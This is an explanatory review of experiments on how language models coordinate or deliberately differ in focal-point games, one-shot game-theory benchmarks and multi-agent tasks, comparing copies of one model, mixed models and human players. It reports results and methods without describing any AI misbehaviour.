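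In the divergence game, people gave varied answers without consistently avoiding the obvious ones. Their most common answers were still rose for a flower (only 10 percent), Ford for a car manufacturer (12 percent) and pizza for a food (7 percent), but the remaining answers were widely spread.

The models avoided the rose and named sunflowers and orchids most often, at about 10 percent each. Their five most common answers made up 35 percent of the total, compared with 37 percent for people. As a group, the models were about as varied as people on this question. Copies of the same model can still often give the same answer, because each model may keep naming the same few flowers.

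The questions about numbers and letters provide better evidence that models look for a focal point. When the models were picking without a reward, the number 1 was their fourth most common choice, with 5.8 percent of answers. In the coordination game, it was the most common, with 78.8 percent. The letter E rose from fifth place to first, with 50.1 percent. E is the most common letter in English text, and people also shifted to the number 1 in the study by Mehta and colleagues.

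How much the reward helped the models depended on the question. The sum of the squared shares of the five most common answers estimates how often two answers drawn from the 16 models' combined answers would match. Only about one such pair in 16 comes from the same model. The last column gives the equivalent estimate for two people, with the correction for a small group.

| Question | Models, picking | Models, coordination game | People, coordination game |
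|---|---|---|---|
| Car manufacturer | 85% | 96% | 29% |
| Flower | 52% | 88% | 71% |
| Colour | 61% | 70% | 44% |
| City | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Athlete | 48% | 29% | 13% |
| Disease | 19% | 20% | 28% |

People sometimes matched each other better than the models did. When asked to name a disease, 51 percent of people chose cancer. The models split between influenza, diabetes, cancer, covid-19 and Alzheimer's disease, and none of these had more than a third of the answers.

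The reward even reduced agreement among the models when they named an athlete. When picking, 68 percent of their answers were LeBron James. In the coordination game, 37 percent were James and 34 percent were Lionel Messi. One possible explanation is that in some runs the models looked for the most famous athlete in the world, while in others they kept the first name that came up. Whatever the cause, trying to find a focal point can reduce agreement when there are two good candidates.

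Some of the human participants' answers also reflect where they live. Ford was their most common car manufacturer in every condition, and 7 percent of those trying to match named the American football player Travis Kelce. Ballestero and colleagues recruited from one country because a shared culture may help people coordinate. A more international group would probably match less often, which would widen the gap between people and models in the coordination game. The experiment does not show how large that gap would be in another country, though Aharon and colleagues compare models with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham on other questions.

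### Does similarity carry over from picking to playing?

Ballestero and colleagues also compared how often each pair of models, including each model paired with itself, agreed when picking without a reward and how often it agreed in each game. Pairs that agreed often when picking tended to agree often in both games. Most pairs agreed more in the coordination game than when picking, and every pair except Gemma 3 paired with itself agreed less in the divergence game than when picking.

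The self-agreement rates in the table of models show the same tendency. Across the 16 models, self-agreement when picking correlates with self-agreement in the coordination game (0.67) and in the divergence game (0.60). Without Gemma 3, these correlations fall to 0.58 and 0.42, and with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.42 could be due to chance.

These correlations fit the idea that primary monoculture helps models match and makes it harder for them to differ. They do not prove causation, because a model that concentrates on a few answers whatever the prompt will have a high rate under every goal.

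Differences in temperature do not account for the pattern. The researchers ran each model at its default or recommended setting, which was 0.5 for eight models and 1 for the other eight. A lower temperature should make a model's copies more alike, yet the models at 0.5 had an average self-agreement rate of 50 percent when picking, compared with 66 percent for those at 1.

A model with a high starting rate can still change its behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 89 percent when picking to 26 percent in the divergence game. Gemini 2.0 Flash started much lower, at 66 percent, but fell only to 42 percent. In further runs, the researchers varied the temperature, the description of the partner and the model's persona, but people remained better at differing throughout.

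### Other models and later tests

*Can LLMs Coordinate? A Simple Schelling Point Experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of matching with a somewhat newer group of models. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 75 short prompts. A model scored one point for each of the other four that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 had the highest average, 1.84 points per prompt, and the lowest average was 1.64. Averaged over all pairs, two models gave the same answer 43 percent of the time.

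That is somewhat below the 52 percent that Ballestero and colleagues found across their models, but the prompts differed, and the author deliberately included some hard ones, such as one for a surprising word. All five models answered "Paris" when asked for a European capital and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. The author had expected more agreement overall, including complete agreement when the models were asked for a moon or an island. The test had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or worse.

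The exact rates in the main experiment may not apply to the many models released since November 2025. The closest follow-up from 2026 appears to be by Sinishaw and colleagues, who tested copies of one model in several games, also without human participants. They found that identical reasoning helped in coordination games and hurt when the players had to differ.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still resemble one another when they aren't rewarded for it. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' rankings with those of human readers. After the main analysis, the researchers tested four more OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. As they had predicted, agreement between models kept rising, while agreement between models and readers stayed near the level of agreement between two readers.

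In the same study, a single pair of models from rival laboratories agreed with each other 75 percent as strongly as a model agreed with itself. The corresponding ratio for Ballestero and colleagues' models is 62 percent when picking and 72 percent in the coordination game, but 30 percent in the divergence game. A ranking task with no reward for differing cannot show whether the newest models have become better at giving different answers from their own copies.

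## Where models fail to match: fixed options, culture and mixed pairs

Models lose much of their advantage over people at matching when the players choose from a short list. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered. Without a reward for matching, the models agreed with one another far more than people did. With a reward, a mixed group of seven models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

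### Choosing from a list

The human answers come from experiments that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues reported in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). One Nottingham question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Some participants picked whichever option they liked, some guessed what a partner would choose, and the rest tried to choose the same option as a partner.

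Bardsley and colleagues tested two explanations of how people find focal points. Players might predict what first comes to other people's minds, or they might use team reasoning, which means looking for a rule that would serve both players well if both followed it. One experiment supported the prediction explanation, and the other supported team reasoning.

Aharon and colleagues used 14 questions from each city. They asked each model every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. In the coordination game, they told each model that its partner was another language model and that both would earn points if they chose the same option. They did not mention that the partner might see the options in a different order.

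The results use the normalised coordination index, which is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores 1 on average, and players who always match get a score equal to the number of options. On a five-option question, a score of 2.5 means two players match half the time. Averages over several questions give more weight to questions with more options, because their maximum score is higher.

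The table gives average scores for people and two families of models. The Llama column pools answers from three Meta models, and the Qwen column pools answers from two Alibaba models.

| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guessing | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordination game | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
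| Nottingham, guessing | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordination game | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People scored near the level of random choice when picking, and their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they tried to match in the coordination game. The models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29, so most of their success at matching on these lists comes from primary monoculture, the similarity they already have when nothing rewards it.

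The mixed group that fell behind people in Nottingham combined these five models with two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. Models from a single family matched more often, so at least part of the mixed group's deficit comes from different families choosing different answers. Aharon and colleagues write that people in Nottingham still beat single families at guessing and coordinating, but in the averages above, people beat only Qwen, only in the coordination game, and by only 0.04.

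### Questions on which people and models parted ways

Four of the Nottingham questions show what went wrong.

| Options | Answer people favoured | What models tended to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two options, about which they split |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | The option at the top of the list |
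| Win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | Win money | Win chocolate |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often 1979 |

The question about prizes produced one of the largest gaps between people and models. In the coordination game, people scored 4.33, meaning that two people matched 87 percent of the time. This was nearly triple the 1.46 they scored when picking. The models scored 2.71, or 54 percent, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when picking, so trying to match did not help them.

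The question about years illustrates what Aharon and colleagues call a lack of numerical common sense. The year 2000 stands out as a round number and the start of a new millennium, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Few people would notice that, so 1979 is a poor focal point for matching them.

On the question about states, the models chose the top option almost every time. Two players who follow this rule always match if they see the same list, but they often fail to match if the order differs. For example, if a model always takes the top option and each of the three orders starts with a different option, two runs match only when they get the same order, which gives a score of about 1.6 instead of 5.

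This rule is more reasonable than Aharon and colleagues suggest. They call it largely uninformative and note that people rarely use it, but the prompt gave the models no hint that the order varied. In one example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between Alpha and Beta. It chose Alpha, reasoning that an option listed first is often a focal point. The shuffled lists therefore probably understate how well copies of a model would match if they all saw the same list.

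Models also favoured central options, such as the middle number in a range. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort answers by whether each option was central, extreme, the only one with some property or the only one without it. In Nottingham, people's answers were spread more widely than those of GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, which were concentrated among the central options. The sorting involves some judgement because an option can fit several categories. For example, the year 2000 is both the latest year on its list and the only one that ends in three zeros.

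### More reasoning and a cultural prompt

Aharon and colleagues ran both GPT-oss models at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably improve matching and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option anyway.

Longer reasoning could also lead to obscure answers. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the English league. It also chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Aharon and colleagues count both as overthinking, but red may have been a good choice, since it was also the most popular colour among people trying to match in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues.

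The researchers tested three additions to the prompt, including the instruction to think like a local. For that instruction in the coordination game, they told the model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and that it should choose what the two of them would like to do or obtain. The Amsterdam version changed only the city. In one of the other additions, they asked for an option that was entirely different from the rest, and in the other, for one that was unique, extreme or central.

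Only the cultural prompt helped consistently. The table gives scores in the coordination game.

| | Llama, standard prompt | Llama, cultural prompt | Qwen, standard prompt | Qwen, cultural prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.18 |

The cultural prompt also raised the mixed group of models to at least the human level in both cities. On the question about times of the week, the prompt led models to choose Saturday night almost every time, which raised their score to 4.74, a 95 percent chance of matching.

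It did not help on the question about states. Asking for the most different option worked better there, because Ontario is the only Canadian province on the list. The models then scored 2.86 in the coordination game, close to people's 2.88. But people had matched on Florida, so the models' improvement would not have helped them match a person. Similarly, the same request raised the models' score on the question about prizes to 3.25, and their most common answer became "win nothing".

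The cultural prompt may work by giving every model the same preferences, without making any of them better at predicting a partner. It raised Qwen's score in Amsterdam from 1.77 to 2.98 when Qwen was only picking and had no partner to predict. That is higher than the 2.80 Qwen scored in the coordination game with the same prompt.

The prompt also changed the partner from a language model to a person, but this change alone probably matters little. When Ballestero and colleagues told models they were playing with a person, self-agreement in the coordination game rose by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. A bigger practical limit is that every model in the cultural test received the same instruction. A company can add the instruction to its own model's prompt, but usually not to an unknown partner's.

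### Matching between a person and a model

Models that score high with each other may not match people. To test this, Aharon and colleagues compared 50 answers from people with 50 drawn from a mixture of people's answers and GPT-oss-120B's. With the standard prompt, mixing lowered the score in the coordination game by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the cultural prompt, mixing lowered it by 0.09 and 0.49.

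These drops understate the difficulty, because many pairs in a mixed group consist of two people or two runs of the model. If half the answers came from each source, half the pairs would contain one person and one model:

mixed score = ¼ × people's score + ¼ × model's score + ½ × person–model score

In Nottingham, people scored 2.18, so the mixed score was about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. The model's expected score with itself is at least 1, the score for random choice, so the person–model score was at most about 1.03. A person and GPT-oss-120B would therefore have matched about as often as two players choosing at random, or less often. If the model scored 2 with itself, close to the Llama and Qwen results, the person–model score would have been about 0.5.

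However, the people had tried to match another person, and the standard prompt described the model's partner as another language model. With the cultural prompt, which did describe a person, the same calculation gives a person–model score of at most 1.79, which is better than chance but still below what two people achieved.

GPT-oss-120B did much better with people in a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several discs of different values. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of them. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 percent of it.

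In one game, Blue's square is in row 6, column 2, and Yellow's is in row 6, column 9. The discs lie as follows.

| Disc's value | Row, column | Closer player |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8, 1 | Blue |
| 3 | 4, 4 | Blue |
| 3 | 1, 7 | Yellow |
| 1 | 1, 8 | Yellow |
| 2 | 9, 8 | Yellow |

If both players give each disc to whoever is closer, they earn 6 points each. If both claim everything, they disagree about every disc, worth 12 points in total, and lose 2.4 points each. Although the players want different things, they can use distance as a focal point.

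Aharon and colleagues paired each model with choices that university students had made in an earlier study of the game. The table shows average total payoffs over the ten boards when a model or a fixed rule played Blue.

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Human partner's payoff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 |
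| Rule: give each disc to the closer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Rule: claim every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

People earned more with GPT-oss-120B than with another person, and the model earned more than a human Blue player did. The smaller model earned as much as the larger one, but its partner earned much less. As with the multiple-choice questions, raising the reasoning level made little difference to the model's own payoff and did not reliably raise its partner's.

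The simple rule based on distance still beat both models in combined payoff. GPT-oss-120B may have done well here because the prompt gave the position of every disc and player, so finding the focal point required no knowledge of Nottingham. The students' choices were fixed in advance, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a model over several games, or whether they would play differently if they knew their partner was a model.

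The search-and-rescue test used records of 65 missing hikers. A language model received a map centred on the search's starting point and predicted where the hiker would be found. Four alternative prompts emphasised human movement and prominent features such as trail junctions and shorelines. The best of them reduced the average error across all cases by only 11 metres.

The added prompts helped more when the hiker had turned up near a prominent feature. GPT-5.5 judged that 36 cases fit this description, and their average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose only 19 cases, and their average error fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. In the other cases, the prompts usually made the predictions worse.

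Before sorting the cases, both models received the location where each hiker was found. A rescue team would not have that information, so it could not know when to use the prompt. Because the researchers tried four prompts, one was more likely to appear to help by chance, and the result for Gemini's 19 cases would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The test is also only loosely related to coordination games, because a lost hiker may not be trying to guess where rescuers will look.

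### Models from different companies

The forum experiment described earlier, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, tested whether reasoning models from five companies could match without a list. GPT-5 earned 138 of a possible 300 points over the 75 prompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 each earned 128, DeepSeek-R1 earned 127, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 123.

All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. Four named Springfield as a minor town in the USA, and four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an unusual phrase. That phrase is the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence without meaning.

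Other prompts produced little agreement. When asked for an AI model, Grok 4 answered "Grok". When asked for an animal, it answered "llama", while the others chose dogs and cats. The prompt "A rich man" drew five different answers, including "A poor man" and "If I were a Rich Man". A commenter thought the models had misunderstood the task. The experimenter replied that the reasoning he had read showed they understood it but sometimes found no obvious answer.

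Each model answered each prompt only once, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance. The models also never answered the prompts without a reward for matching, so the scores cannot separate deliberate coordination from shared habits. In its written reasoning, Claude did discuss what other models would choose and used the term "Schelling point", another name for a focal point. This is evidence that Claude tried to coordinate, but it does not show how many extra matches resulted.

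Two models can also fail because each assumes that its own convention is the obvious one. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to name it. Alice can signal with a light, but the players have not agreed what the signal means. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

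Partners who have never agreed on a code do best to remove the wall. Pairs of models from different companies often used the light instead and scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then used it to mean a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean a dog and called that the natural convention.

More reasoning had mixed effects in this game too. It led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often but made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinate worse. Newer models were not always better either. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

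Newer models coordinate much better when they can test their strategies first. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play cooperative games. A model could run its program with a partner program it had also written, and revise both, before its program played with one from a separate session.

In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 with their own partners and 7.3 with programs from other sessions. Programs trained by a conventional method also scored 7.5 with their own partners, but only 1.6 with partners from other training runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs also worked well with programs written by other companies' models.

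Chirra and colleagues found that more capable models wrote more compatible programs. These models were newer than most of those Hayler and colleagues tested, but they also had time to experiment and played longer games, in which programs could adapt to each other. The results therefore do not show that the same models would match more often on a single question with no chance to practise.

### Why open questions gave models a larger lead

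On Ballestero and colleagues' open questions, copies of one model matched 72 percent of the time and people matched 31 percent of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with normalised index scores. If every Amsterdam and Nottingham question had five options, as the four in the table above do, dividing the index scores by five converts them to matching rates.

| Questions | People | Models |
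|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 31% | 52% for two models drawn from the 16 |
| Amsterdam lists | 37% | 45% for Llama, 38% for Qwen |
| Nottingham lists | 44% | 50% for Llama, 43% for Qwen |

On this rough comparison, the gap narrows partly because people do better with a list. A list of five options excludes most of the answers people might give to an open question, and even random choices match 20 percent of the time. The people came from different countries and answered different questions, so the list may not explain the whole improvement.

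The models' age alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of the models in the main Amsterdam and Nottingham results date from 2024, but one of them, Llama 3.3, was also tested in the experiment with open questions, where its copies matched 81 percent of the time in the coordination game.

Mixing models has a clearer effect. Ballestero and colleagues saw matching fall from 72 to 52 percent when they switched from pairs of copies of the same model to pairs drawn from all 16 models, with the questions and instructions unchanged. Aharon and colleagues found more agreement within model families than across them. They also isolated the effect of reasoning level by varying it while keeping the models and questions the same.

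The effect of the list itself remains uncertain because neither experiment asked the same models the same question both with and without options. A direct test would do this, and would also compare partners who see the options in the same order with partners who see them in different orders. A model that always picks the top option would match its copies every time if the order were the same, but much less often if it differed.

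## Copies of one model in one-shot games

Some experiments pair models only with copies of themselves. Their advantage is that researchers control the payoff for every combination of choices and what each copy knows about its partner and its own position in the game. However, without human participants, these experiments cannot show whether models coordinate better or worse than people.

### Thirteen models playing their own copies

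Sinishaw and colleagues told 13 models that they were playing with copies of themselves. Two were commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. The copies saw a table of payoffs, could not communicate and played only once. The researchers ran about 53,000 tests, covering seven scored two-player games, some control games and a set of team games.

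Each copy wrote down a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoffs from the two lists. A model could therefore randomize evenly between A and B by writing 50% for each, without having to behave randomly.

The score rates the players' total payoff on a scale where the worst possible joint outcome is −1, a symmetric equilibrium is 0 and the best possible joint outcome is 1. A symmetric equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If a game has several, the one with the lowest total payoff is set to 0.

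Suppose a divergence game has two actions and gives both players 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Copies that always choose the same action score −1. Copies that choose each action half the time differ in half of their games and average 0, which is the most that players with identical probabilities can achieve. In the matching version, copies that choose evenly also average 0, but they can easily beat this by both always choosing A, which scores 1.

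| Game | How it works | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both gain by choosing the same action | 0.86 to 1.00 | Two come close to the commercial models |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating pays most if both do it, but a safe action guarantees something | 0.86 to 1.00 | Two score 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Chicken | Each prefers to hold firm, but the worst outcome is both holding firm | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
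| Divergence | Both gain by choosing different actions | 0.86 to 1.00 | Several below −0.5 |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different action | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, some strongly negative |
| Public goods | Both benefit from a contribution, but only the contributor pays for it | 0.47 to 0.60 | Two score 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate | 0.47 to 0.60 | Most score 0.2 to 0.65 |

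Gemini 3.5 Flash did even better, with a perfect score in five of the seven games. Larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B were among the models that scored below −0.5 in the divergence game. In the two-action example above, such a score means that copies of a model differ less than 25 percent of the time. With ten actions, it means they differ less than 45 percent of the time, although choosing at random would succeed 90 percent of the time. Copies of each model put most of their probability on the same action. A poor ability to act randomly cannot explain this, because the models only had to state their probabilities.

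### How some copies beat the limit

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the divergence game, which is equivalent to copies choosing different actions at least 93 percent of the time in the two-action example. Copies that receive identical prompts cannot differ that often, so something almost certainly distinguished them.

The paper is unclear about whether each copy knew its player number. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", but later explain the failures by saying that the copies had no player index to break the tie, and they do not print the prompt. If each copy knew its number, Player 1 could take A and Player 2 could take B. A payoff table can also break the tie, because each copy has to know whether the first or the second figure in each cell is its own.

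The battle of the sexes gives stronger evidence that the copies had different information. In the paper's example, matching on A pays one player 3 and the other 2, and the equilibrium in which both players randomise pays them 1.2 each, or 2.4 in total. These figures fit a game in which matching on B pays 2 and 3 and failing to match pays nothing. Two copies that chose A with the same probability would match at least half the time and earn at least 2.5 in total, more than the equilibrium's 2.4, so they would score above 0. Gemma 4 e4B averaged −0.88 over versions with two to five actions, which is too low for its score in the two-action version to have been above 0.

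With the payoffs in the example, a score of −0.88 would mean that the copies matched only about 6 percent of the time. If both copies saw the actions in the same order, they must have been choosing from different distributions, probably because each chose the action it preferred. Unequal payoffs can therefore lead copies to choose differently without helping them match, unless both follow a rule about whose preference wins.

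The gap between the commercial and open-weight models in the divergence game may thus reflect how well they use a label or a position in the table, and is not evidence that Gemini and GPT can break symmetry without either. Sinishaw and colleagues also told every model that it faced a copy, so the scores cannot show whether knowing this helped.

### Larger teams in the same benchmark

In the team games, the researchers divided four to six copies of a model into two teams. They left out the two commercial models because of the cost, so these results cover only open-weight models.

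When agents had two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 models scored below 0 in the coordination game, where both teams earn more if similar shares of their members choose each action. The same eight scored below 0 in a congestion game, where everyone loses when too many agents use the same resource. All 11 scored above 0 in a game that rewards the teams only if enough members of each team choose a given action.

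Adding a third action lowered most scores further. In the coordination game, the score of Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in these games, fell from 0.13 to −0.12. In the two-player games, scores changed little between two and ten actions. The researchers suggest that this difference may arise because a team member must predict how several teammates will split across the actions. The team games also have different rules from the two-player games, so the number of players may not explain the whole decline.

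### Splitting some targets and meeting on others

Yuan and colleagues tested the same agents on both matching and diverging. In DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to clear eight balls. Exactly one agent must take each light ball, the kind described earlier, but both must take a heavy ball at the same time. In other versions, drones survey areas or robots search indoor locations, such as a bedroom or a fridge.

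Only the first step of an episode is strictly a one-shot game. Each agent's prompt labeled it Leader or Follower and said that both agents reasoned identically apart from the label.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its thinking mode turned off. The table shows how often the agents cleared all eight targets across 150 episodes per cell.

| Instructions to the agents | All light (split) | All heavy (meet) | Four of each |
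|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Choose the option that stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Work out the task and use the role | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The 97 percent for heavy balls is impressive because the agents needed at least eight steps to meet on eight balls, so they could make only two mistakes. The same shared preferences hurt the agents with light balls, where they collected nothing in nearly half of all steps. Agents picking at random would have finished that setting 98 percent of the time.

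Not every model does poorly with light balls. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the first instruction, its copies succeeded 93 percent of the time with light balls and 83 percent with heavy ones. This model had a different way of choosing, which made it easier for its copies to split up but harder for them to meet.

### Why predicting a copy does not help enough

Thinking about what a partner will do is a natural way to coordinate without communication. It relies on theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds. But when the partner is a copy of the same model, an agent that imagines its partner's reasoning mostly repeats its own.

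If the Leader and the Follower both think of the red ball first, each predicts that the other will take it and reaches for blue instead. Both predictions are wrong because both agents have abandoned their first choice. Thinking one step further only moves them both to the next ball.

Prediction accuracy fits this account. On the first step, agents predicted their partner's choice correctly 92 percent of the time with heavy balls but only 34 percent with light ones. With light balls, accuracy was still only 31 percent on later steps, when agents could see their partner's earlier moves, because copies tend to revise their predictions in the same way after a collision.

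Prediction still raised success with light balls from 41 to 73 percent. It led the agents away from the most obvious ball, and random differences between their runs then made them choose different balls more often. With heavy balls, those differences lowered success from 97 to 87 percent. When several balls seemed equally likely, one run could settle on green and the other on yellow, although both had started from the same reasoning.

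More elaborate prediction did not solve the problem. Agents that inferred the intention behind their partner's moves succeeded 69 percent of the time with light balls and 72 percent with heavy ones. Agents that tested hypotheses about their partner's strategy succeeded 66 percent of the time with light balls and 62 percent with heavy ones.

### Taking a share fixed by a public role

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy called Theory of Scene, in which each agent answers two questions about the situation instead of making the prediction. The first is whether the work is already divided. It is when only one cook controls the oven, but not when two robots face the same eight balls.

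The agent then works out what each target requires:

- If both agents must act on it together, they take the first such target in a shared order.
- If only one agent can use it, they divide the targets by role.
- If the work has stages, each agent does the stage that belongs to its role.

In one episode with four heavy and four light balls, the list began with the heavy ones: red, blue, green and yellow. Both agents recognised that they had to choose the same ball and took red. By the fifth step, only the light balls were left, listed as orange, purple, pink and brown. The Leader took orange and the Follower took purple. The agents used the list order for both tasks, but their Leader and Follower labels mattered only when they had to choose different balls.

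The agents did not always divide the balls correctly. With light balls, they still collected nothing in 15 percent of steps, but they had time to recover within the ten-step limit.

The remedy also supplies much of the convention, since the prompt includes instructions to meet on the first suitable target and to divide exclusive targets by role. The high success rates therefore show that the model can recognise which rule applies and follow it, but not that copies would invent the rule themselves.

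The extra instructions do not seem to be the whole explanation. When Yuan and colleagues added the same two questions to the prediction method, success rose from 73 to 89 percent with light balls but fell from 87 to 69 percent with heavy ones. The agents now had the rule, but they still acted on separate predictions that could disagree.

### Removing the label or changing the list

The researchers kept the remedy and changed only the label to see how much the public role mattered. The table shows success with light balls at three temperatures.

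| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| A0 and A1 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Without labels, both agents derived the same order and had no way to claim different parts of it. Raising the temperature barely helped, even though choosing at random would have finished nearly every episode. With heavy balls, which did not require the agents to choose differently, they succeeded 100 percent of the time in all nine conditions.

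Labels alone were not enough either. At temperature 0, agents labeled Leader and Follower never cleared the light balls when they had no rule for using those labels.

A difference in list order can unintentionally lead agents to choose different targets. In another test, one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order. With this change, agents told simply to take the most useful action cleared the light balls 95 percent of the time, up from 41 percent, but never cleared the heavy ones. Both agents were probably choosing from the top of their lists, which now began with different targets.

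Agents using the remedy did better, succeeding 99 percent of the time with light balls, 93 percent with heavy ones and 83 percent with four of each. Their prompt included a warning that their lists might differ, and they often sorted the names alphabetically to get a shared order.

### Mixed models and more agents

If copies fail because they process the game in similar ways, a different model might make a better partner. Yuan and colleagues paired the main Qwen model with Gemma-4-26B and with a smaller Qwen model. Each cell shows success with light balls first and heavy balls second.

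| Partner of Qwen3.5-35B | Most useful action | Predict the partner | Use the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 41%, 97% | 73%, 87% | 99%, 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53%, 99% | 79%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51%, 78% | 81%, 81% | 98%, 100% |

Pairing different models helped with light balls, but both mixed pairs still did worse there than random choice unless they used the remedy. The smaller Qwen model also made meeting harder. Models from different developers can share enough habits to collide, and a weaker partner can add new mistakes as well as different habits.

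A difference in reasoning could matter more than a difference in model. Two copies of the main model cleared the light balls 97 percent of the time when only the Follower made a prediction. The Follower could predict the obvious choice and avoid it, because the Leader was not doing the same. When the Leader made the prediction instead, the success rate was only 74 percent, perhaps because the Leader expected the first ball to be its own.

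Yuan and colleagues also increased the team from two to five agents. With light balls, the methods without the remedy showed no common trend, since a collision wastes the step only for the agents involved. With heavy balls, all of these methods got worse. If each agent reaches for the intended ball with probability 0.9, two agents both reach for it 81 percent of the time, but five all do so only 59 percent. Teams using the remedy remained near perfect.

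The remedy eventually became less effective in a different game with up to 100 agents. They harvested from a common pool of 100 units, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to the original 100. The group could therefore take 50 units each round without shrinking the pool. Five agents could take ten units each, but an equal share for 100 agents was half a unit, and the game allowed only whole numbers. Half the agents had to take one unit and the other half nothing, so they could no longer decide how much to take by dividing the harvest equally.

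### When agents know that their partner is identical

Hayler and colleagues tested how copies use the knowledge that Sinishaw and colleagues gave to every model. They used the cat-and-dog game described earlier, in which Alice can remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points or signal with the light for a possible 10.

The signal could be safer to use when a model knows its partner is a copy. If the model always takes a lit bulb to mean "cat", its copy should do the same. The researchers compared the usual prompt with one stating that both players were the same model in different roles.

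Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made most of them coordinate worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. After being told, it did so only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Bob can't infer the animal from a light that is always on, so guessing would earn an average of 0 instead of the guaranteed 5. When Alice saw a dog, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from removing the wall more than 95 percent of the time to around 50 percent.

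The models seem to have assumed that they shared a convention with their copies, even though they had no consistent one. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception under the original prompt. It reliably used the light to mean a cat, which let it coordinate with itself.

Knowing that they shared an identity hurt Alice and Bob even though they had to agree on a code, which complicates Sinishaw and colleagues' view that this knowledge helps players who need to match. This may be because matching on a single action requires one common preference, while a signal works only if Alice uses it differently for the two animals and Bob interprets it as she does.

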